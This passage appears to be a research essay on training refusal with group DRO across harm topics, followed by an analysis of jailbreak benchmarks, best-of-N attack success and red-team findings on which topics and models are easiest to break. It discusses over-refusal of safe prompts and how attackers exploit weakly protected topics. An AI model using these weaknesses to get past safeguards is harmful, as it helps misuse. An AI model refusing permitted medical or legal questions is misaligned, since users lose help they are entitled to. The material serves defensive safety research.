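| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
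|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | None | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Training and validation | 90.2% | 80.7% | 58.0% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Validation | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| SSA (infers groups) | Validation | 89.0% | 89.8% | 69.9% |
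| GIC (infers groups) | Validation | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |

CivilComments tests whether a model can classify online comments as toxic or not, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims can act as a shortcut. Group DRO is still close to the best on Waterbirds and CelebA, and methods that infer the groups now do about as well with far fewer labels. Small differences in the table mean little because some of its figures are identical to those in *Let Samples Speak* (2025), so they were probably copied from the original papers and not measured under the same conditions.

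The largest gap in the table, between average-loss training and everything else, depends heavily on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and picked the ones with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Average-loss training then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, only 1.6 points behind group DRO, compared with 28 points in Jo and colleagues' table. Group DRO was still ahead by about 7 points on CelebA and 10 on MultiNLI. But this tuning needs group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points on its worst group.

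Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, reached a more skeptical conclusion. They spent more than 10,000 GPU hours training models on seven image datasets, most of them about differences between demographic groups. Compared with well-tuned average-loss training, group DRO improved the worst group's score on only two datasets, by at most 1.7 points, and slightly lowered it on the other five. Randomly altering the training images, a common technique that ignores groups, improved the worst group's score on six. Tan and colleagues suspect that Waterbirds makes these methods look better than they are, because a background is easier to correct for than a subtle difference between groups of people. However, they score everyone in a demographic group together, whatever the correct label, which can hide failures on a rare combination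 like blond men.

Group DRO is also sensitive to wrong labels. When Jo and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the Waterbirds training labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9%, and with 30% flipped it fell to 52.2%. This is probably because mislabelled examples dominate the smallest group, waterbirds on land. With 10% of labels flipped, about 350 landbirds on land are labelled "waterbird", while only about 50 waterbirds on land keep their correct label. If the groups follow the given labels, nearly nine in ten examples in this group are mislabelled, and group DRO gives the group a large weight because its loss stays high. POTER still reached 85.3% with 30% of the labels flipped.

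### When simple balancing is enough

Balancing falls short of group DRO most clearly on MultiNLI. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, group DRO reached 78.0%, compared with 69.6% for reweighting and 68.9% for subsampling. Sagawa and colleagues had found similar results, with 77.7% for group DRO and 64.8% for reweighting. The shortcut in Waterbirds applies to every image, but only about 7% of the pairs in MultiNLI contain one of the negation words, so the model has to learn the real task anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing then does more harm than good, because removing this fairly mild shortcut means discarding most of the data or repeating the rare examples too often. Group DRO can stop adding weight to a group once its loss has come down.

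Balancing is therefore a sensible first choice when one strong shortcut appears in most of the data and the developer knows the groups. It takes little compute, and subsampling needs little tuning. Group DRO is more likely to be worth the extra effort when the shortcut is mild or the groups differ in difficulty.

Sometimes neither method will help much, because the balance of the groups hardly matters. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on data in which one group made up anything from 0% to 100% of the examples. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had seen none of them. The difference depended on how far apart the pretrained model's activations placed the two groups. For two versions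 of a model that share the same activations and differ only in the balance of their fine-tuning data, they prove that:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

ε measures how much the distribution of activations differs between the two groups among examples with the same label, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, rebalancing can't change either group's accuracy by more than 4 points. A developer can estimate ε before paying for new data.

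### Choosing the groups

Group DRO and balancing both depend on the list of groups, and the obvious list can be wrong. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was less accurate for one sex. Balancing the data by sex didn't fix it. Later work found that men and women had different proportions of chest drains and ECG wires in their images, and the model was using these as signs of disease.

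They recreated this situation in four datasets, with a shortcut that was more common in one group than in the other. Average-loss training reached 70.5% accuracy on the weaker group. Group DRO and resampling averaged 69.9% on that group when the training groups combined the label with the attribute that showed the gap, and 77.9% when they combined the label with the shortcut. Training with randomly chosen groups generally did worse than training without groups.

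Smaller mistakes in the list did much less damage. Splitting the right groups more finely made no significant difference, and both methods still beat average-loss training when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong. In one test, Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO on CelebA without labels for who was male. They formed 64 groups using one related feature, whether the person wore lipstick, and four irrelevant ones. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% for average-loss training.

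Long lists of shortcuts, however, split the data into many groups. A dataset with two labels and three possible shortcuts already has 16, and some may contain hardly any examples. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that a few examples can't represent the variety within a group, however much weight they get.

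## Applying worst-group training to refusal

A developer could treat each harm topic as a group and use group DRO to train a model hardest on the topics it handles worst. Researchers have adapted group DRO to language models, but their groups have been countries, clusters of similar text or difficulty levels, not harm topics.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

The closest existing method comes from Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair:

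margin = β × (change in log-probability of the preferred response − change in log-probability of the rejected response)

loss = −log σ(margin)

Both changes are relative to the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts the margin into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all pairs. Ramesh and colleagues apply the group DRO objective to the same loss, so they minimize the average loss of the group where that average is highest.

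The weights change much as they do in group DRO, with a correction for group size:

1. Draw a pair at random from all N pairs in the data. Call its group g, and the number of pairs in that group N_g.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(step size × loss × N ÷ N_g), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model on that pair, in proportion to the group's weight times N ÷ N_g.

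The factor N ÷ N_g makes up for the fact that pairs from small groups come up less often.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey questions about politics, religion, technology and other subjects. Their groups were people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named a country, the preferred response was the most popular answer there, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random. They trained Gemma-2B using a method closely related to DPO, both with and without the group weights. Averaged over five runs, the weighted version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on its worst group. Most of the extra weight went to the two groups the model had handled worst at the start.

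Simulations with two artificial groups help explain when the method is useful. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size did nearly as well as the group-robust method. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, weighting by size changed nothing, while the group-robust method still reduced the worst group's loss. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally hard. Harm topics usually differ in both size and difficulty, so it is reasonable to try the method on them.

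Ramesh and colleagues call their method GRPO, which is also the abbreviation for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a much better-known and unrelated algorithm. In that algorithm, a "group" is a set of answers that the model writes to one prompt, and training rewards each answer according to how it compares with the others. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) is about the better-known algorithm. A survey, *RLHF* (2025), calls Ramesh and colleagues' method GR-DPO, which avoids the confusion.

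### What other methods use as groups

Group-invariant learning needs no group labels. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) add a classifier that sorts a model's responses into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible. The model then trains to maximize:

average reward − penalty × variance of the groups' average rewards

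The groups are whatever the model currently finds easy and hard, so they may not match any topic. Zheng and colleagues report that their method did better than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on general assistance and summarization. For safety, the drawback of the variance term is that it can reward a model for getting worse on its best group, which group DRO never does. Suppose two equally large groups have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, for an average of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04. If the penalty weight is above 5, the model would improve its score by lowering the better group's reward to 0.5.

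*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups reasoning problems by difficulty. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use six clusters of similar text from a dataset about emotions. One part of their method reweights groups and includes Ramesh and colleagues' approach as a special case. When the mix of clusters changed between training and testing, that part alone barely helped the worst cluster. Its accuracy rose from 76.2% with ordinary DPO to 76.8% in a small Qwen model and stayed at 83.4% in a small Llama model. A different part, which ignores groups and guards against small changes to the prompt, raised the worst cluster's accuracy in the Qwen model to 80.4%.

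Other "distributionally robust" methods do not use groups. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against a general shift in people's preferences, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) guards against unreliable rankings of several responses.

*FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Ramesh and colleagues' method on questions about European financial regulation. The method raised a small model's average score by 0.088 on a five-point scale, while DPO raised it by 0.113. The test had only 100 questions, so the difference could easily be noise. The average score also doesn't show whether the worst group improved, which is the method's purpose.

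*Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024) uses harm categories only in scoring. Its overall safety score is a weighted average over six categories, not the score of the worst one.

### Two groups for every topic

Applying group DRO to refusal would fail if the groups were only harmful prompts divided by topic, because a model that refuses everything has a very low loss on every such group. Even without group DRO, a model that López-Ávila and colleagues trained on political refusals alone refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts.

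Each topic therefore needs a group of prompts that the model should refuse and a group that it should answer. In a should-refuse pair, the preferred response is a refusal or a safe partial answer, and the rejected one is harmful. In a should-answer pair, the preferred response is helpful and the rejected one is a needless refusal. Here are some invented losses for three models:

| Group | Refuses everything | Careless about medicine | Tells requests apart |
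|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, should refuse | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Medicine, should refuse | 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| Weapons, should answer | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Medicine, should answer | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Highest loss, should-refuse groups only | 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| Highest loss, all four groups | 3.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

Group DRO would select the model that distinguishes requests it should refuse from those it should answer, provided that all four groups are included. If only the should-refuse groups were included, it would select the model that refuses everything.

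A single should-answer group for all topics wouldn't be enough. Suppose a model refuses every medical question. Its loss is 3.0 on harmless medical questions and 0.2 on other harmless prompts. If medicine makes up 5% of the harmless prompts, their average loss is only 0.34, and the model looks better than the one in the last column of the table.

The two-sided groups have the same structure as those in Waterbirds, with topic in place of background. A model that refuses whenever it sees the word "explosive" is like one that labels every bird on a lake a waterbird. But the model's shortcut may instead be alarming words on any topic. A developer would then need to split the groups by wording as well, since group DRO did not help Alloula and colleagues' models when the groups left out the real shortcut. With ten topics, that would mean 40 groups instead of 20.

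Some recent training methods treat harmful and harmless prompts differently but don't distinguish between topics. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* puts safety first in the reward for harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, the reward uses the minimum of several scores, so a safe but useless answer gets a low reward. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies constraints to each example instead of to a group average, including one against refusing safe prompts. Its safety examples come from the three most common of 14 harm categories, which probably leaves out the topics that most need attention.

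The should-refuse and should-answer groups for a topic must also use the same kind of loss. López-Ávila and colleagues trained their political model to reproduce refusals on harmful prompts, but on harmless prompts they penalized it for departing from its original behavior. That penalty starts at zero, so under group DRO the should-answer groups would get hardly any weight until the model had already started to over-refuse.

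### Hard topics and neglected topics

A high loss on a topic can mean that training neglected it or that it is hard. Results in *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggest that some topics are much harder than others. The researchers edited a small part of each of six models to make it refuse one category of request, and adjusted the strength of the edit to limit refusals of harmless prompts. The edited models refused up to 92.8% of hateful requests. On health and legal advice, no model refused more than about two-thirds of the requests it should have, even though the researchers allowed more refusals of harmless prompts there.

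Group DRO would keep adding weight to a topic like this long after the model had stopped improving on it. A developer can avoid this by comparing each loss with the best one achievable:

excess loss = loss on the group − lowest achievable loss on the group

Suppose the loss is 0.60 on medicine and 0.40 on fraud, but the lowest achievable losses are 0.55 and 0.10. Ordinary group DRO would focus on medicine because its loss is higher. The excess loss, which is the gap between the current loss and the lowest achievable one, is 0.05 for medicine and 0.30 for fraud, so training on excess loss would focus on fraud. A developer who considers some harms worse than others could also multiply each topic's excess loss by a severity weight.

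To estimate the lowest achievable loss, the developer can train a separate copy of the model on each topic and measure its loss on new examples from that topic. Each copy must be trained on both harmful and harmless requests. Copies trained only on harmful requests would learn to refuse everything, and the estimate would be close to zero for every topic. The estimate is also unreliable for topics with few examples, because a copy trained on only 50 will do badly. This makes the topic look harder than it is and hides the neglect that the method is supposed to correct.

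### Wrong labels and small topics

Mislabelled examples would get extra weight here, as they did on Waterbirds. Suppose a model handles weapons and medicine equally well, with a margin of 3 in favor of the better response in every pair. Its loss is about 0.05 on a correctly labelled pair and 3.05 on a pair with the labels reversed. If 1% of the weapons labels and 10% of the medical labels are wrong, the average loss is 0.08 on weapons and 0.35 on medicine. Group DRO would then shift weight to medicine and teach the model more of the labelling mistakes.

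Labels are likely to be worst on the topics where the model looks weakest, because people and judge models disagree most about advice. Rakhmasari and colleagues had three judge models compare two answers to each of 2,134 questions about financial regulation. All three preferred the same answer on 858 questions. Of those 858 pairs of answers, 359 also had a clear difference in quality, and the researchers trained on those.

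Cleaning the data before reweighting it seems to matter. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) used fine-tuning data that included harmful examples. Ordinary training produced a harmfulness score of 0.426 (lower is better). Reweighting alone reduced it to 0.377, and filtering out the most harmful examples reduced it to 0.205. However, discarding every disputed pair would remove many of the hardest cases, much as standard pipelines drop the prompts that a model won't refuse. Sending disputed medical pairs to doctors would cost more but keep those cases in the data.

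Jian and Yang's method offers another partial defense. Ordinary DPO always rewards a larger margin, however confident the model already is. If the developer assumes that up to a share ρ of a group's labels could be wrong, their version of the loss is lowest at a finite margin:

best margin = log((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

This is about 4.6 if ρ is 1% and 2.2 if it is 10%, so the model becomes less confident on topics with doubtful labels.

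Small topics cause a different problem, because a single pair can sharply raise their weight. In Ramesh and colleagues' survey data, the smallest group had 309 of 2,539 questions, so N ÷ N_g was about 8. For a harm topic with 50 of 10,000 pairs, it would be 200. With a step size of 0.01 and a loss of 0.69, drawing one pair from that topic would roughly quadruple its weight before rescaling. Drawing one from a group with half the data would raise that group's weight by 1.4%.

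Drawing equally often from every group avoids these jumps but repeats the examples in small groups. With 20 groups and 30,000 draws, the model would train on each pair in a group of 50 about 30 times. It could memorize them, which would lower the group's training loss, and therefore its weight, while the model still failed on new prompts. This happened with photographs of blond men in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Early stopping helped there and would probably help here. The developer could also set the weights using held-out examples, but ten held-out pairs from a group of 50 would give a very noisy estimate of the group's loss.

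### Low loss and unsafe answers

Even with clean labels and large groups, DPO loss is a poor measure of how often a model breaks the policy. The margin measures change since the start of training, so it starts at zero for every pair. Every group therefore starts with the same loss of 0.69, even if the model fails on 1% of weapons requests and 30% of medical ones. After that, the group weights depend on how quickly the model learns to separate the responses in each group, which may have little to do with its violation rate.

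DPO also trains on only the two responses in each pair, so a model can become much less likely to write the rejected answer and still write a different harmful one.

Supervised fine-tuning has a similar problem. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares training on one fixed refusal, on one fixed but unrelated sentence, and on safe responses written for each prompt. Like a target that doesn't depend on the prompt, the fixed refusal was easy to learn and easy for later fine-tuning to overwrite. If the should-refuse examples all end in the same apology, their loss could fall quickly without the model learning what makes the requests harmful. The should-answer groups would reveal some of this failure, provided their prompts closely resemble the harmful ones.

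A better approach is to set the weights from measured behavior. Every few hundred steps, the developer would have the model respond to held-out prompts from each group, use a judge to measure the violation and over-refusal rates, and raise the weights of the groups with the highest rates. With 20 groups and 200 prompts in each, every check would require generating and judging 4,000 responses. The judge's errors would directly influence training, so a judge that wrongly marks many financial answers as violations would push the model toward refusing financial questions.

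Reinforcement learning suits worst-group training because it already scores the model's own responses. A developer could adapt the approach that groups reasoning problems by difficulty, using two-sided harm topics as the groups instead.

### Topics that nobody listed

Reweighting can't add information about a topic, such as legal advice, if the training data has no examples of it. A model could do equally well on all 20 groups and still do badly on topics outside them.

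Pham and colleagues name their fixed list of harm categories as a limitation and suggest clustering or a list that adapts over time. Clustering could reveal a neglected subject within the existing data, such as tax evasion inside a broad fraud category, and Zheng and colleagues' method might identify the hard part of a topic without needing a label. Neither can find a subject that is missing from the data, so a developer also has to look at what people ask in practice and check whether new subjects fit the existing categories.

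Training on the worst group could still help an unlisted topic indirectly. A model that can no longer rely on alarming words may learn a more general rule about harm. It could also learn 20 narrow rules, and the existing experiments don't show which is more likely.

### Reweighting compared with collecting more data

The main alternative to reweighting is collecting more examples of a weak topic. New examples add information, such as a way of asking about drug doses that the old data didn't include, while reweighting only changes how much the model learns from each existing example.

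The loss on the training examples helps to show whether more weight or more varied data is the more promising approach. If the model still does badly on the medical examples it trained on, other topics may be outweighing them in training, and giving them more weight could help once the developer has checked the labels. If it does well on those examples but badly on new medical prompts, extra weight can't reduce the training loss much further, and the model needs more varied data.

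Collecting data is also less risky than group DRO. A few hundred new matched pairs are unlikely to destabilize training, and the developer can reuse them for the next model. Group DRO needs tuning for each model, and its advantage over simple balancing was small on most of the image datasets. But good new data can be expensive on specialist topics, where a doctor or lawyer may have to write realistic harmful requests and judge the answers. If the developer already has thousands of medical examples that average-loss training underuses, it is cheaper to try reweighting them first.

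Developers can sometimes make the adjustment after training. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) compares two ways to reduce a classifier's more harmful errors. One weights those errors more heavily during training, and the other trains normally and applies the weights to the finished model's predictions. On average, the second approach did better in every application tested, even when measured by the weighted loss that the first approach trains on. For pneumonia in chest X-rays, it reduced that loss by about 7%. A chat model has no single cutoff that a developer can lower for medicine, but an external filter does, and Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 had a similar effect. Any test of group DRO should therefore compare it with fixes that don't require retraining.

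### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have trained refusal with harm topics as the groups and measured the topic gaps afterwards. Ramesh and colleagues mention topics and helpful or harmful data as possible groups, but tested neither. The experiment would be fairly simple to run:

1. Choose ten topics, including medical, legal and financial advice, and write matched harmful and harmless prompts for each. Keep an eleventh topic out of training altogether.
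2. Give seven topics 1,000 training pairs on each side and the other three only 100. Repeat the experiment with different topics in short supply, to separate the effect of scarce data from the effect of the subject.
3. Train five versions of the same model: one on average loss, one with equal sampling from all 20 groups, one with group DRO on excess loss, one with group DRO on 20 random groups of the same sizes, and one on average loss with 500 new pairs for the weakest topic.
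4. Allow every version the same number of training steps and tuning attempts, and train each five times with different random seeds.
5. Test each version on 500 new matched pairs per topic, using one policy and a judge checked against human labels on every topic.

With 500 harmful prompts, a comparison of two trained models would detect a fall in the violation rate from 20% to 13% about 85% of the time. The five runs would also show how much of a difference is due to the random seed.

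The main result should be the change in the rate on the topic that was worst under average-loss training, with that topic identified using a separate set of prompts. The change in the worst-topic rate can be misleading because a different topic may become the worst. Marchenko and Somov (2026) found this problem in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, which compared prompts for classifying text and measured accuracy on the worst group. One prompt improved the detection of toxic comments in Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points, but the worst-language score rose by only 2.4 because German had become the worst.

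Luck can also make a useless method look good. On another dataset, the best of 36 prompts improved worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points, but Marchenko and Somov calculated that the best of 36 would gain 2.7 points on average even if none were better than the original. Anyone comparing many training settings should calculate how much the best one would gain by chance. The number of groups also affects the results. When Marchenko and Somov divided one set of test examples into ten random groups, the number of significant gains fell from 17 to zero. The researchers should therefore publish the topics, sample sizes and main measure before training starts.

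They should also use at least two models from different developers. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly helped the worst group on one model, but none of the gains held up on either of two other models. Training changes may carry over between models better than prompt changes do, but nobody has shown this for refusal.

Group DRO would pass the test if it lowered the violation rate on the weakest topic by more than equal sampling did, without raising over-refusal on any topic. If random groups worked just as well, the benefit would have come from some side effect of the training rather than from grouping by topic. New data will probably work best on the three scarce topics, where the model has the most left to learn. Group DRO is most likely to work on topics like medical advice when examples are plentiful but the right answer is hard to learn.

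## What differences between topics give an attacker

If a model refuses less reliably on some topics, someone who wants to misuse it might simply go where it is weakest. The argument that topic gaps help attackers has four premises:

1. A model protects some topics less well than others.
2. An attacker can find out which topics those are.
3. The attacker can achieve their aim on a less protected topic.
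4. The gap remains when the attacker deliberately tries to get round the safety training.

The first premise is fairly safe to assume, if only because OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately protect biology and cybersecurity more heavily than other topics. Whether the other three hold depends on what the attacker wants and how hard they try.

### Any harmful output, or one specific thing

Some attackers would accept any harmful output. For example, a person who wants a screenshot to embarrass an AI company doesn't much care whether it shows a slur or a recipe for a drug. This attacker can choose the topic, so their chance of success depends on the violation rate for the model's worst topic. If a model has a violation rate of 0.1% on 19 topics and 5% on the twentieth, the attacker can choose the twentieth and have a 5% chance on each try.

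Other attackers need help with one specific task. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon is affected only by the model's violation rate on chemical weapons, not by its willingness to write gory stories. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) cites reports that one such attacker, the terrorist group Boko Haram, trains its members to bypass models' safeguards to get help with weapons and attack planning.

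Many attackers are somewhere in between. A fraudster who wants money could switch from fake investments to fake invoices if the model helped more with those, but probably wouldn't switch to explosives. So the third premise holds fully for the first kind of attacker, partly for the fraudster and hardly at all for the person who needs a chemical weapon.

Model M's reckless medical and financial advice therefore endangers its ordinary users much more than it helps attackers. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, left professional advice out of their test for a related reason. Their safety standard allows full answers on medical, legal and financial topics as long as the model adds a disclaimer, which an attacker would ignore.

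An attacker with a specific aim may also need many correct answers. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, distinguishes a single toxic response from a method that reliably produces accurate, harmful information over many interactions. If a project needs 20 correct answers and each try has a 1% chance of producing one, the attacker will need an average of 2,000 tries, or 20,000 if the chance is 0.1%. They also have to recognize the correct answers, which is hard for someone who needed help finding them.

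### What happens after a thousand tries

Low violation rates are less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If every try has the same chance of success, p, and the tries are independent, then after n tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the violation rate is 0.1% on one topic and 1% on another, an attacker's chances of at least one success in 100 tries are about 10% and 63%. In 1,000 tries, they are 63% and nearly 100%. A patient attacker will probably succeed on either topic, but the better-protected one takes ten times as many tries on average.

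Attempts probably aren't independent, though, because a violation rate is an average over many different requests. Suppose a model always answers 1% of the harmful requests on a topic and never answers the rest. Someone who sends 1,000 different requests will almost certainly get a harmful answer, but someone who picks one request at random and sends it 1,000 times has only a 1% chance.

Real models are somewhere between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the chance of success as varying from request to request according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It separates an attacker who sends a new random request each time from one who keeps trying the same request. The table applies this to the two invented topics:

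| Attacker | Violation rate on the topic | Success after 100 tries | Success after 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random request each time | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| New random request each time | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| Same request each time | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| Same request each time | 1% | 22% | 37% |

The last two rows use distributions with α = 0.01 and β = 9.99 on the safer topic, and α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 on the weaker one, so most requests have almost no chance of success and a few have a much higher chance. The first two rows describe an attacker who wants any harmful output, and the last two are closer to the situation of an attacker who needs one specific answer. For the second attacker, the difference between topics lasts much longer, and after 1,000 tries success is still about eight times as likely on the weaker topic as on the safer one.

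If every try had the same, independent chance of success, the chance of continued failure would shrink exponentially with the number of tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses experiments in which average success over many prompts improved much more slowly, following a power law, as we would expect if some prompts were far harder than others.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that plain requests rarely succeeded on a single try but succeeded much more often over 100 repeats. In one manual check, about 42% of 50 harmful goals had at least one success in 100 attempts. If every try were independent and equally likely to succeed, that would imply a chance of about 0.5% per try. But the same 42% could come from a model that often answers 21 of the goals and never answers the other 29, so the paper warns against inferring a single chance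 per try from the result.

People differ in how often their attacks succeed, just as requests do. In a November 2026 contest described in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If everyone had sent the same number of messages, nearly 1,300 each, and every message had been equally likely to succeed, almost everyone would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people did. Many of the others probably gave up after a few messages, so this doesn't prove that skill matters, but the average rate is clearly a poor guide to any one person's chances.

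An attacker can also learn from failures, in which case the formula for independent tries overestimates the model's safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-identical, independent and adaptive tries produce different success curves, and recommends that testers choose the number of tries in advance and report results for each try as well as the total.

### How easily an attacker can find the weak topic

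An attacker can learn about some weak topics from published documents. System cards report results by topic, and Anthropic has published a list of the cybersecurity harms that Claude Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. An attacker can also find weak topics by trying each one.

Suppose a model's violation rate is 0.1% on nine topics and 1% on a tenth. An attacker who picks a topic at random for each try succeeds 0.19% of the time, so the first harmful output takes about 530 tries on average. An attacker who knows the weak topic needs about 100. A script might make the extra 430 tries in minutes, but they could be a serious obstacle if the company bans accounts that send many harmful requests.

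This knowledge is less useful to an attacker with a specific aim, who can't change topic but can change model. They would gain more from knowing which model is weakest on their topic. FAR.AI, a research organization, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300.

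### How eleven topics fared under attack

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published the most direct evidence on the fourth premise in October 2026. Maple and colleagues selected 24 harmful prompts on each of 11 topics and sent them to eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They then altered the same prompts with known jailbreaks and sent them again. A group of judge models marked a response as a violation if it treated the harmful behavior as acceptable or gave practical help with it, with slightly different rules for privacy and sexual content. The table shows the average violation rates over all eight models:

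| Topic | Plain requests | Under attack | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 |
| Nonviolent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 |
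| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All topics | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

The highest rate for any topic is 13 times the lowest with plain requests, but only about 1.5 times the lowest under attack. The best-protected topics lose most of their advantage, and violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons lose the most.

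The rates for plain requests also predict the rates under attack only weakly. Across the 11 topics, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.50. With so few topics, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.85, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. The large differences between these topics for someone who only asks plainly become much smaller with a known jailbreak.

Maple and colleagues explain that a successful attack can reduce refusals most on the topics where models refuse most often. A shared refusal mechanism would also produce this pattern, because an attack that got past it on one topic would probably work on the others. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) reports evidence for such a mechanism from 1.9 million responses by 61 model configurations. A single dimension accounted for most of the variation in safety, which suggests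 that models refuse different kinds of harm in largely the same way.

### Reasons to doubt the convergence

Maple and colleagues selected the 24 prompts on each topic rather than sampling them at random. They started with about 12,000 prompts and kept those to which at least two of 12 models had responded unsafely. For each topic, they then took the 75 remaining prompts that the most models had handled safely, and reviewers chose the 24 that were clearest and easiest to alter. This selection leaves room for an attack to raise the violation rate, but the plain rates don't measure how often these models fail on a typical request. The lowest rate, for violent crimes, comes from just three violations in 192 responses.

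The average also combines very different models. Violation rates rose by about 21 points on average for the three smaller models, so the average for the five larger ones must have hardly changed. Three of the larger models had lower violation rates under attack than on plain requests. They may have recognized the attacks or failed to understand the altered prompts, and the judges may have misread some responses. The convergence could therefore come mostly from the small models. Checking this would require a separate table for each model.

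The judges are a bigger problem. On 859 responses that people had labeled, the judges missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses. The second figure can't hold across the benchmark. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and most unsafe ones would report a violation rate of at least 37.9% on every topic, yet the highest rate in the table is 22.66%. Correcting the attacked rate for indiscriminate weapons with these error rates gives an impossible result:

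(17.85% − 37.9%) ÷ (83.6% − 37.9%) = −44%

The false-alarm rate in the main test must have been much lower, but nobody knows how much lower or whether it was the same for plain and altered prompts. The labeled responses came from only 15 prompts, and one person labeled most of them.

False alarms shrink the ratio between topics' rates. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the judges would report true rates of 2% and 15% as 11.5% and 21.0%. If they raised few false alarms on plain requests, the topics would seem to converge under attack even if the attacks had affected them quite differently.

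I still think some of the convergence is probably real, because it has a good explanation and the ratio changed so much. But I have little confidence in the exact rates.

### Gaps that survive

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards by attacking them, and it has found differences between topics that persist even against skilled attackers who are free to change their approach. Davies, who works there, describes a model that took his team about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics, a 30-fold difference.

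AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives two likely reasons why some topics are better protected than others. Companies add monitoring models that cover only one kind of misuse, and topics with few legitimate uses are easier to defend without inconveniencing ordinary users. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by then, so the extra protection only slowed attackers down.

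These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Maple and colleagues, who tested open-weight models. A jailbreak that defeats a model's general tendency to refuse could affect all topics at once, but a separate biology filter would still be in place. So the differences between topics most likely to survive an attack are those that companies create deliberately by adding defenses around the most dangerous topics. If a model refuses plain requests about a topic only because their wording triggers refusal, that protection may disappear as soon as a request takes an unfamiliar form, which is an example of mismatched generalization.

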